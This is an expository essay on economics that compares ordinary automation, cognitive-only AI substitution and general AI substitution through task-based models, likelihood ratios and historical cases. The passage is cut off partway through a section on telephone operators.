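# Labor market signals that would distinguish general substitution by AI from ordinary automation

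## What is being distinguished, and what makes a signal informative

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. So far, machines have taken over only some of what workers did, and people have moved to work that machines did badly or not at all, including some that nobody had done before. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the possibility of general substitution, in which machines can do nearly everything employers pay people for, including kinds of work that do not exist yet. Both ordinary automation and general substitution would begin with some people losing work to machines, and for a while the figures on jobs and pay could look much the same.

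The remedy depends on whether technology replaces workers altogether or moves them into different jobs. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) argued that in the first case governments will have to deal with lasting unemployment and growing inequality. In the second, the main problem is training. Bessen judged in 2015 that computers were mostly moving people into different jobs.

### Tasks, and what happens when a machine takes one over

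Economists who study automation tend to analyze tasks instead of whole jobs. A task is a unit of work that contributes to output and an employer can assign to a person or a machine. A job is a bundle of tasks. Bank tellers, for instance, cash checks, count the money in the drawer, order bank cards, exchange currency and answer customers' questions. A new machine usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest. *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, points out that people with the same job title in different decades may therefore do very different work.

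*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) analyzes automation's consequences for workers as a balance of opposing effects. The displacement effect lowers demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for labor because automation makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it and producers need more labor for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect also raises demand for labor, as new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

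Cash machines had both displacement and productivity effects. US banks installed them from the 1970s, and in large numbers from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, a branch in an average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But a branch with fewer tellers costs less to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. For every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers before, there were now 143 branches with about 1,860. On these figures, the new branches made up for four-fifths of the loss, and Bessen found no decrease in total teller jobs while the machines spread.

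The work also changed, with handling cash mattering less and dealing with small businesses and selling financial products mattering more. The tasks that gained value were mostly old ones, so graphic design is a better example of reinstatement. The internet created demand for web designers, and smartphones then created demand for people who could design for small screens.

Teller employment has since declined. Customers who deposit checks by phone have little reason to visit a branch, and the number of branches has been falling. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 13% fewer by 2035, compared with 3% growth across all occupations. Ordinary automation can therefore shrink an occupation for years. The decline in teller jobs is not evidence that machines can also do the work former tellers move into.

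### Three hypotheses

*Ordinary automation* means that machines take over particular tasks while people keep an advantage in others, including newly created ones. It can still cause severe hardship, so hardship alone doesn't distinguish it from general substitution. The Congressional Research Service cites research that links such disruptions to long-run losses of income, social connections and health among people who lose their jobs, and the new jobs may go to different people in different places.

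*General substitution* means that machines can do nearly all paid tasks, including new ones, at a cost that competes with wages. It differs from ordinary automation mainly in what happens to the new tasks. Suppose AI makes it much cheaper to design a house, and the extra building creates new work, such as checking each design against local flood forecasts. People get at least part of that work under ordinary automation, but under general substitution AI can do it from the start, so the reinstatement effect stops helping workers.

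General substitution also depends on cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He adds that this may not be practical for every task, since some may take so much computing that people remain cheaper. An AI therapist that worked well but cost ten times as much as a human one would meet Restrepo's definition but fall short of general substitution. A high employment rate alone does not rule out general substitution, because in Restrepo's model people can go on working for positive wages, though the cost of the computing that could replicate their skills caps those wages.

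*Cognitive-only substitution* is the intermediate case, in which AI can do nearly all computer-based work but not most physical or in-person work. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into an intelligence sector, whose tasks can be done remotely, and a physical sector, whose tasks require physical presence. Surgery, arguing a case in court and classroom teaching all count as physical, however much thinking they take. According to the estimate the paper uses, the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months. The price of industrial robots fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every thirteen years. If anything like that gap persists, AI could take over office work long before machines can do most physical or in-person work.

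It is uncertain how much of the economy this would cover. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and infer that remote tasks are a large share of all tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges one of the strongest current models to be "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

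Under cognitive-only substitution, unlike general substitution, care homes, kitchens and building sites would still need people and could hire some of the workers whom offices no longer wanted. Anyone who looked only at offices could easily miss this difference, because hiring of programmers, analysts and paralegals would fall and few new office jobs would appear for them in either case. Wages may still fall eventually. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, they first rise with automation and then fall as workers crowd into physical work. But people would still have a lot of paid work in which machines cannot yet compete, and policies to expand that work would make more sense than they would under general substitution.

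### Capability, adoption and outcome

People arguing about AI and jobs often conflate what AI systems can do (capability), what firms and workers use them for (adoption), and what has happened to employment and pay (outcome). Each can change without the others.

AI does worse on tests that imitate paid work than headlines suggest. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of the 240 projects, which is still low but a very fast rise from 2.5% eight months earlier. Newer models have come out since.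 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work and none met the standard it sets for employees. Models do better on ordinary benchmarks partly because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to the test, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) explains. On this evidence, general substitution had not arrived by late 2026, but labor market data might reveal whether the economy is moving toward it.

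Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed and how firms are weighted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Large firms use AI more, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. Around the turn of the year it was 32% rather than 18%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

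In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a jump in reported AI use across that date may be partly due to the new question. A firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot also counts as a user, the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts office around AI.

Many labor market studies rely on AI exposure, a score that can measure either capability or adoption. It can reflect how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or how much researchers observe it doing. According to a review of the research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, several clerical and office administration occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. If employment in those occupations fell, researchers using potential exposure might attribute the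 fall to AI even though few people in those occupations were using it.

Finally, labor market outcomes have many causes. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. An economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) points to an aging workforce and to immigration, which reduce the number of jobs the country must add to stay at full employment. Neither the payroll figure nor the unemployment rate isolates AI's effect.

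New technologies also take time to affect the labor market. Industry took decades to rebuild its factories around the electric motor. The Congressional Research Service thinks generative AI may spread faster, because much of the work it affects is already done on computers. Even so, very capable systems could exist for some time before they noticeably affected payrolls. A calm labor market shortly after a large gain in capability would therefore be expected under either hypothesis.

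### The likelihood ratio

The value of a signal depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Its *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the signal under general substitution divided by its probability under ordinary automation. A ratio above 1 favors general substitution, a ratio below 1 favors ordinary automation, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

Two examples with invented probabilities show how much signals can differ in how informative they are. Suppose a wave of layoffs that executives attribute to AI has a probability of 0.9 under general substitution and 0.6 under ordinary automation, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that the probability of recently created occupations starting to lose workers as fast as old ones is 0.5 under general substitution and 0.05 under ordinary automation, a ratio of 10. If someone initially gave general substitution a 10%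 chance, with ordinary automation as the only alternative, seeing the layoffs would raise that to about 14%, while seeing the losses in new occupations would raise it to about 53%, even though the layoffs would get far more attention.

A probability as high as 0.6 for the layoffs is plausible. As Brookings notes, executives face constant pressure to show that they are using AI, and it is less embarrassing for a chief executive to blame AI for job cuts than to admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Ordinary automation can also produce another alarming event, a fall in the labor share, which is the fraction of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) even attributes 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labor share.

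The absence of a signal is also informative, and it can reverse the ranking. A signal that would nearly always appear under general substitution is most useful when it fails to appear. If the layoffs never came, the ratio would be 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, and the odds on general substitution would drop to a quarter of what they were. If hiring in the new occupations continued, the ratio would be 0.5 divided by 0.95, and the odds would only about halve.

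Each ratio compares only two hypotheses, so cognitive-only substitution needs its own comparison. A collapse in hiring across every kind of office work might be ten times as probable under general substitution as under ordinary automation, but no more probable under general substitution than under cognitive-only substitution. Distinguishing these last two requires looking at physical work.

We can estimate how likely a signal is under ordinary automation from a long historical record. No economy has gone through general substitution, so estimates of how likely the signal is in that case have to come from economists' models and judgment, and two careful people may well reach different numbers.

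The candidate signals are the spread of job losses beyond the occupations most exposed to AI, the hiring of early-career workers (those aged 22 to 25), wages, the appearance of new tasks for people, the labor share, and scoreboards that track the whole economy. They differ in strength and timing. Entry-level hiring may move early because firms can stop recruiting beginners within a few months without dismissing anyone. But it also responds to interest rates and to the correction of past over-hiring, which makes a decline more probable under ordinary automation and moves its likelihood ratio toward 1. Evidence that new occupations no longer need people would be much harder to explain in other ways, but might take years to collect. A government that waits for that evidence could lose the years in which preparation was cheapest, but if it acts on a single bad season for graduates, it may be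 responding to the effects of interest rates.

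## Deriving predictions from economists' models

The models below all build on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task approach. Even a version small enough to work through by hand shows the main difference between general substitution and ordinary automation.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy makes a single product, and making it takes a large number of tasks. Machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. There are K units of machinery and L workers, and one unit of machinery does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do at all. With everything spread evenly, each automated task gets K/b units of machinery and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers. Output is

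Y = (K/b)^b × (L/(1 − b))^(1 − b)

The formula multiplies the two amounts, so extra machinery makes workers more productive. Every task earns the same income, so if employers compete for workers, the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do, 1 − b, and the wage is (1 − b)Y/L.

With one worker (L = 1) and four units of machinery (K = 4), raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 increases output from 2.8 to 4.0. The labor share falls from 70% to 50%, but output grows enough that the wage still rises slightly, from 1.95 to 2.0. Raising b further to 0.8 increases output only to 5.0, while the labor share falls to 20% and the wage halves to 1.0.

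The gains run out because machinery becomes scarce. At b = 0.3, each automated task has 13.3 units of machinery while each remaining task has only 1.4 workers, so automating another task frees labor for tasks that are very short of it. At b = 0.8, each automated task has 5 units of machinery and each remaining task has 5 workers, so automating another would bring no gain. The cost of renting a unit of machinery has meanwhile risen from 0.21 to 1.0, the same as the wage, so a firm would have no reason to automate more tasks even if it could.

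Two economies with different technology can therefore have the same output, wage and labor share. In one, b can't exceed 0.8 because machines can't do the remaining fifth of the tasks. In the other, machines can do every task, but there are only four units of machinery, so it isn't profitable to use them for more than 80% of the tasks.

The two cases diverge when investors add machinery. Suppose K rises to 40. With the cap, the wage rises to 6.3 because workers are now scarce relative to machinery. Without the cap, firms automate until the wage again equals the machine's rental cost, at which point machines do about 97.6% of tasks. Workers and machines are then interchangeable, and output is K + L, or 41. One more worker adds as much output as one more unit of machinery, so the wage stays at 1 and the labor share falls to 2.4%.

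| Machinery (K) | Tasks machines do (b) | Output | Wage | Rental cost of a machine | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.95 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.8 (technology allows no more) | 31.5 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.976 (technology allows everything) | 41 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4% |

So the hypotheses differ in whether more capital still raises wages. One year's figures for wages and the labor share can't show which is true, and even a long period of flat wages may not. If b rose from 0.5 to 0.95 while K rose from 4 to 40, the wage would be about 2.0 both before and after, even though people would still have an advantage in a twentieth of all tasks. If automation then paused and investment continued, wages would start rising again, but under general substitution they would not.

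New tasks for people lower b. If enough of them appeared to bring b from 0.8 back to 0.7 while K stayed at 4, the wage would rise from 1.0 to about 1.46 and the labor share from 20% to 30%, before counting anything the new tasks add to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, consider such tasks more powerful than productivity gains in counteracting the effects of automation. They also warn that workers may lack the skills the new tasks require, which would delay the recovery in wages. Under general substitution, new tasks would not lead to a recovery in wages.

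### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers replace labor with capital when their relative price changes. In the worked example it is exactly 1 as long as b stays fixed, so the labor share stayed at 20% when machinery grew tenfold under the cap. Extra capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above 1, but raises labor's share when it is below 1, because the tasks done by people then limit total output.

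Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a more general version of the formula in which the elasticity between tasks can take other values. With an elasticity of 0.5 and b still at 0.8, raising K from 4 to 40 lifts the wage from 1.0 to 12.8 and the labor share from 20% to 71%. Ordinary automation can therefore coincide with a rising labor share if investment outpaces the automation of further tasks.

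Once machines can do every task, the elasticity of substitution between tasks no longer limits how easily machines can replace workers. Wiring can't make up for missing plumbing in a house, but if machines can do both jobs as well as people can, a builder will replace people with machines whenever machines are cheaper. Korinek and Suh prove that, however poorly tasks substitute for one another, labor stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. From then on, capital and labor are perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole, so the elasticity between them is effectively infinite.

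Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are far below what general substitution would produce. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019 and, less precisely, 0.72 for eleven other industrialized countries. Earlier studies that they cite range from 0.5 to 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.92, growth in capital alone would have slightly raised the US labor share, so its fall needs another explanation, such as machines taking over more tasks. All these estimates come from economies in which there were many tasks machines could not do, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do them. An estimate that rose far above 1 as the capital stock grew would be a reason to take general substitution seriously.

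Autor and Kausik also prove that the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In the worked example, that share is about 58% with four units of machinery per worker and about 33% with forty. A labor share of 45% would mean more automation than the level that maximizes wages in the first case, and less in the second. A falling labor share is hard to interpret without knowing how much capital the economy has per worker.

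### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh also model how the range of tasks machines can do expands as computers improve. They order tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Walking on two legs over uneven ground, which most people find easy, takes far more computing than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

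They define tasks much more narrowly than a job description does. Teaching economics, for instance, breaks down into recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' expressions and many other things. At this level of detail, they argue, innovation mostly recombines old tasks. Prompt engineering, the writing of instructions for AI systems, was new as a job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If they are right, new job titles are weak evidence that people keep an advantage. It would be more informative to know whether people or machines are doing the new jobs a few years later.

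The outcome depends largely on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can get. If there is no limit, machines take over more and more tasks but never all of them. If there is one, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing capacity, machines reach it at some date and can do every task from then on, which corresponds to general substitution.

Even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, wages depend on whether investment, which makes people's remaining tasks more valuable, keeps up with automation, which leaves them fewer tasks. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year, then with the values that Korinek and Suh choose for their simulations, faster automation speeds up wage growth until the rate reaches 9%. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment can't keep up, and wages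 fall to the rental cost of machines and stay there, although some tasks always remain that only people can do. There is little reason to trust these exact percentages, since the same assumptions imply that a fully automated economy would grow by 18% a year. But the model does show that people could keep an advantage in some tasks and still see their wages collapse.

In the bounded case, wages collapse however much people save and invest. They may well rise first, because the same step of automation displaces fewer workers relative to the remaining tasks early on than it does later. Going from 50% to 55% of tasks automated raises the number of workers per remaining task by about 11%, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as abundant as labor and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2. Wages climb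 steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines do 91%.

Their simulations put dates on this sequence. All four begin with machines doing about 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income:

- With business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete.
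- If machines can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- In a "bout of automation", machines rapidly take over a large fraction of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, stay low while the economy builds up capital, and begin to recover around the ninth year.

Rising wages are therefore weak evidence against general substitution. In the 20-year case, someone who checked only wages could be reassured for years. A collapse in wages isn't conclusive either, because wages also collapse in the bout of automation, which Korinek and Suh say could come from AI quickly automating cognitive jobs, a case close to cognitive-only substitution. For several years, wages alone would not distinguish that collapse from a permanent one.

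A shortage of computing power could make the early figures even harder to interpret. After a sudden advance in AI, there may be too few chips to run it everywhere it could work. Korinek and Suh show that each additional chip initially lowers wages, because it replaces people directly. Once there are enough chips to take over all the newly automated tasks, adding more raises wages again. A fall in wages during the first years of a data center boom would therefore be consistent with ordinary automation as well as general substitution, so testing whether capital raises wages requires a longer period.

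Future wages also depend on what else is scarce. Land and minerals are in fixed supply, and when Korinek and Suh assign 10% of income to such resources, wages peak after about ten years even with business as usual, and by 25 years they have fallen to the rental cost of machines. But if AI speeds up invention by automating research, each unit of labor and of capital produces more, and wages can grow even after workers have become interchangeable with machines. Wage growth under general substitution would have to come from better technology, not from workers having more capital to work with.

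People might also choose to keep some tasks for humans. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. But as Nottingham notes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, firms have a strong incentive to find ways to automate any remaining human work that pays well. Korinek and Suh leave this incentive out, since automation in their model advances at a fixed pace whatever workers earn. The incentive would probably be weaker for judges than for specialized engineers, because voters may want human judges whatever they cost.

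### When computing sets the wage

Restrepo's model describes the long-run outcome in more detail. It divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes extremely valuable. Restrepo suggests this may include producing food and energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. For this kind, he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

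With AGI and growing computing power, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. If people kept science to themselves while AI did everything else, computing power would keep growing but the number of scientists would not, so science would hold back the whole economy. Using AI for some of the science would soon be worth almost any amount of computing power. Supplementary work does not hold back the economy in this way, and people may keep some of it indefinitely.

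Wages then depend on how much computing a worker saves. Suppose the computing needed to replace an accountant costs $15 for an hour of bookkeeping and $40 for an hour of negotiating with a tax office. The accountant would do best to specialize in negotiating. If AI also negotiates, the accountant earns $40 an hour, because an employer would pay no more than the alternative costs. In supplementary work left to people, the wage is below the cost of the computing, since otherwise firms would automate it. An observer would therefore learn little about which hypothesis was right from seeing many people work as waiters and potters, but would learn more if their pay tracked the price of computing.

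Output in this economy is the sum of what computing and people each produce, whereas before AGI each made the other more valuable. As computing power grows, output grows but total wages stay below a fixed ceiling, so the labor share tends to zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the labor share could take a long time to approach zero after AGI appears. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. At the low end of that range, eight billion people would have about 80,000 times the computing capacity of all the machines. These estimates are very rough, and a machine need not imitate a whole brain to do somebody's job. But a labor share of 50% soon after AGI appears would not show that general substitution had failed to happen.

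Labor market data would give workers some warning if AI is held back by a shortage of computing power, but very little if the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to automate a task. When computing is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it. Wages in an occupation fall for a while as people move out of the automated tasks, but total wages keep rising. When computing is plentiful, firms adopt each breakthrough at once, and employment in the newly automated task drops suddenly. In this case, when a group of workers loses the last task it can do, its wage drops immediately to the cost of the computing that replaces it. Until then the workers' scarcity may have earned them a large premium, so an occupation with unusually fast wage growth could be among the next whose wages drop.

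Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt several of Restrepo's premises in *Discussion*, their published response to him. They expect a mixture of the two transitions, since tasks differ enormously in how much computing and how many new ideas they require. They also question whether computing power will keep growing as he assumes. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for this slowdown, though they have limits too. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have.

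If the cost of AI falls slowly, people could remain cheaper than AI long after it can do their work. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision, which estimates that employing people will remain cheaper for decades for some tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Their evidence about AI's capability is out of date. They reported a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, against 62% for the average person. AI scores have since risen well above that, but this doesn't undermine their argument about cost.

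Thompson and colleagues also object to the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both computing and labor doubles output. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could prevent that. This would slow growth but probably not help workers, judging by wages in Korinek and Suh's simulation with a fixed resource. However, as people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment. If they insist on human teachers or athletes, demand for labor could stay higher than in Restrepo's model. A faster machine would not replace a runner, for example, if spectators are paying to watch humans compete.

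Finally, Thompson and colleagues show that the economy could grow without limit even if AI could do only some tasks, provided those tasks substitute well enough for the rest. A growth boom could therefore happen while people keep a good deal of work that machines can't do.

### Whether wages fall

The two models seem to contradict each other on wages. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's bounded case, while Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If that output were worth more than their wages in the AGI economy, a competitive market would already have moved them there.

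Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing. In the worked example, the wage is 1 both with no automation and when machines can do everything. Between those extremes, the wage peaks at about 2.05 with four units of machinery and about 7.4 with forty. Workers near the peak could therefore lose most of their pay and still earn no less than people did before automation began.

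Thompson and colleagues make this objection in general terms, noting that today's economy is already partly automated and that it's unclear whether workers would gain from full automation. They add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Restrepo notes that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. For someone watching the labor market in 2026, the relevant comparison is with current wages, and nothing in the models guarantees that these will be maintained.

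There is more agreement that the labor share would become very small. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from the AI research organization Forethought, argues that the share will probably approach zero but takes no position on whether wages rise. It adds that a few star entertainers could keep the labor share up while typical wages shrank relative to the economy, so the median wage is worth tracking as well as labor's total share.

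Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital may not grow enough for this to happen. People invest only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting, and rapid progress in AI raises depreciation by making last year's chips obsolete. In the worked example with every task automatable, the labor share is 20% if investment stops at four units of machinery and 2.4% if it stops at forty. The objection is sound, but it affects only how far the labor share falls, not the wage, which is 1 in both cases.

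The most detailed projections for cognitive-only substitution come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They model the United States up to 2030, with AI affecting office, sales, professional and management work but not the tasks of electricians or builders. They assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and all other wages 34% higher.

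This outlook for physical work is better than Kording and Marinescu's, in which wages eventually fall as displaced office workers move into it. The time horizon may explain part of the difference. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030 because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, and until these workers change occupation, they don't compete for electricians' jobs. Rapidly rising pay for electricians would fit either model in the early years. It would also be evidence that general substitution had not arrived, because under general substitution machines could do the wiring.

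The labor market changes little before 2027 in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues therefore consider the mild effects so far compatible with both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one. The lack of large effects up to late 2026 is thus a weak signal, with a likelihood ratio slightly below 1.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The models yield more predictions about wages than about jobs. In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo, wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, so even general substitution causes no lasting unemployment. In reality, firms are slow to cut pay. Korinek and colleagues allow for this and find that the slower wages fall, the more of the damage shows up as lost employment. The same decline in demand for labor can therefore raise unemployment as well as lower wages, so it would be a mistake to look at only one of them.

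None of the models distinguishes workers by age, so the predictions below for entry-level hiring depend on the added assumption that firms stop recruiting before they dismiss people or cut their pay. The other predictions follow more directly from the models, though their timing is very uncertain. Under general substitution, several of the changes might appear only after years of figures that look like ordinary automation.

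| Signal | Ordinary automation | Cognitive-only substitution | General substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of job losses | Concentrated in occupations whose tasks machines take over; other occupations grow | Across most office work; physical and in-person work grows | Across nearly all occupations, unless wages fall far enough to keep people employed |
| Entry-level hiring | Falls in some occupations and rises in others | Falls across office work; holds up or rises in physical work | Falls in office and physical work, or continues at much lower pay |
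| Wages | Rise in the long run, with losses for some workers and possibly a temporary fall overall | Fall behind in office work; rise in physical work at first, and may fall later | May rise at first, then fall to the cost of machines that do the same work; later growth comes only from better technology |
| Effect of more capital on wages | Raises them, after a possible early fall | Raises them mainly in physical work | None, once workers and machines are interchangeable |
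| New tasks | People get many of them | People get mainly those that require physical presence | AI does nearly all of them from the start |
| Labor share | Can fall, hold steady or rise | Falls, but physical work limits the decline | Falls toward zero if capital keeps growing |
| Elasticity between capital and labor | Near or below 1 | Rises for office work; stays low for physical work | Far above 1 for the whole economy |
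| Economy-wide growth | Close to past rates | Can speed up sharply | Speeds up sharply, unless computing, energy or materials run short |

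## What past automation did to jobs, wages and the labor share

Two centuries of ordinary automation show how large these signals can get while people still have other work to move into. The evidence on industrial Britain is mostly national averages, which leave the causes open to dispute. The evidence on telephone operators and industrial robots is better, because economists can compare places that automated with places that did not.

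### British industrialization

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while the average real wage rose by only 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840 than they were. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions of the industrial revolution came into use. Output per worker grew by 0.63% a year, but real wages did not grow.

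The labor share fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about 50% in the middle of the 19th. Over the same period, profits' share of income rose from 20% to more than 40%, partly at the expense of landowners, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. By about 1900 the labor share was back where it had started. Engels published his book around when wages began to catch up. Anyone extrapolating from the previous sixty years would have expected wages to stay flat, as the economists Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all did.

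Allen attributes both phases to technology and investment. New technology raised the demand for capital, which pushed up profits. Since the owners of capital did most of the saving, higher profits funded more investment. Once the capital stock had caught up with what the technology required, wages grew along with productivity. This resembles the race between automation and capital in Korinek and Suh's model, but Allen's model does not divide production into tasks. In his model, new technology has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers, so the close fit to British history is not direct evidence that machines taking over tasks caused the pause.

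Other historians blame bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices early in the century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Cheap American grain then raised real wages after 1870. Allen suspects that these events were incidental, because his model reproduces the main trends without them. That is a weak reason to dismiss them, since he calibrated the model to the same history and we can't observe Britain without the wars or tariffs. He has a stronger case against the theory that surplus farm labor held industrial wages down. Only 36% of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75% to 80% in the poor countries for which the economist Arthur Lewis devised that theory.

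Gregory Clark, another economic historian, disputes that there was a pause. By his estimates, wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the figures Allen prefers, so workers gained more than anyone else. The choice of wage series matters a lot because Allen calculates profits by subtracting wages and rents from total output. If his wage figures are too low, his profit figures are too high by the same amount. Business records provide a partial check. Cotton firms earned between 9% and 13% on their capital around 1800, close to Allen's estimates for the whole economy.

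If Allen is right, wages can lag far behind output for sixty years and the labor share can fall by ten percentage points even while people keep an advantage over machines in a great deal of work.

### The mechanization of farming

The share of American workers who were farmers or farm laborers fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% in 1970. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) traced the decline through census records and found it steady, at about four percentage points a decade.

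Farm machines also came into use slowly. Inventors built steam-powered ones in the early 1800s, but farmers began threshing grain with steam engines only in the 1860s. These engines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, yet they took another half-century to spread. Mechanization was complete only after manufacturers put internal combustion engines in tractors in the late 1910s and early 1920s.

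Farm output kept rising as farm employment fell. Cheaper food did not save farm jobs the way cheaper bank branches saved tellers' jobs, because people can only eat so much. They spent a growing share of their income on other things instead. Blue-collar work held steady at about 40% of employment until 1960, and professional work grew from less than 10% in 1880 to about 45% in 2024. Most of the new jobs were in cities, so the change required mass migration.

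Census totals can't separate the effect of machines on farm employment from the attraction of better-paid city work. But they do show that occupations employing two-fifths of the workforce can nearly disappear without leaving the economy short of jobs. The decline ended because so few farm workers were left to displace.

The slow decline in farm work probably helped workers adjust. When 0.4% of the workforce has to change occupation each year, much of the change can happen as farmers retire and their children choose other jobs. A comparable decline in office work within five or ten years would have no precedent in this record, even if displaced workers eventually found other work.

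### Telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women, and many did it for only a few years when they were young. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened when AT&T, then the largest US employer, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches that let customers dial for themselves.

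AT&T changed to dialing one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which changed by 1940. They compared these cities before and after the change with cities that had not changed, and allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

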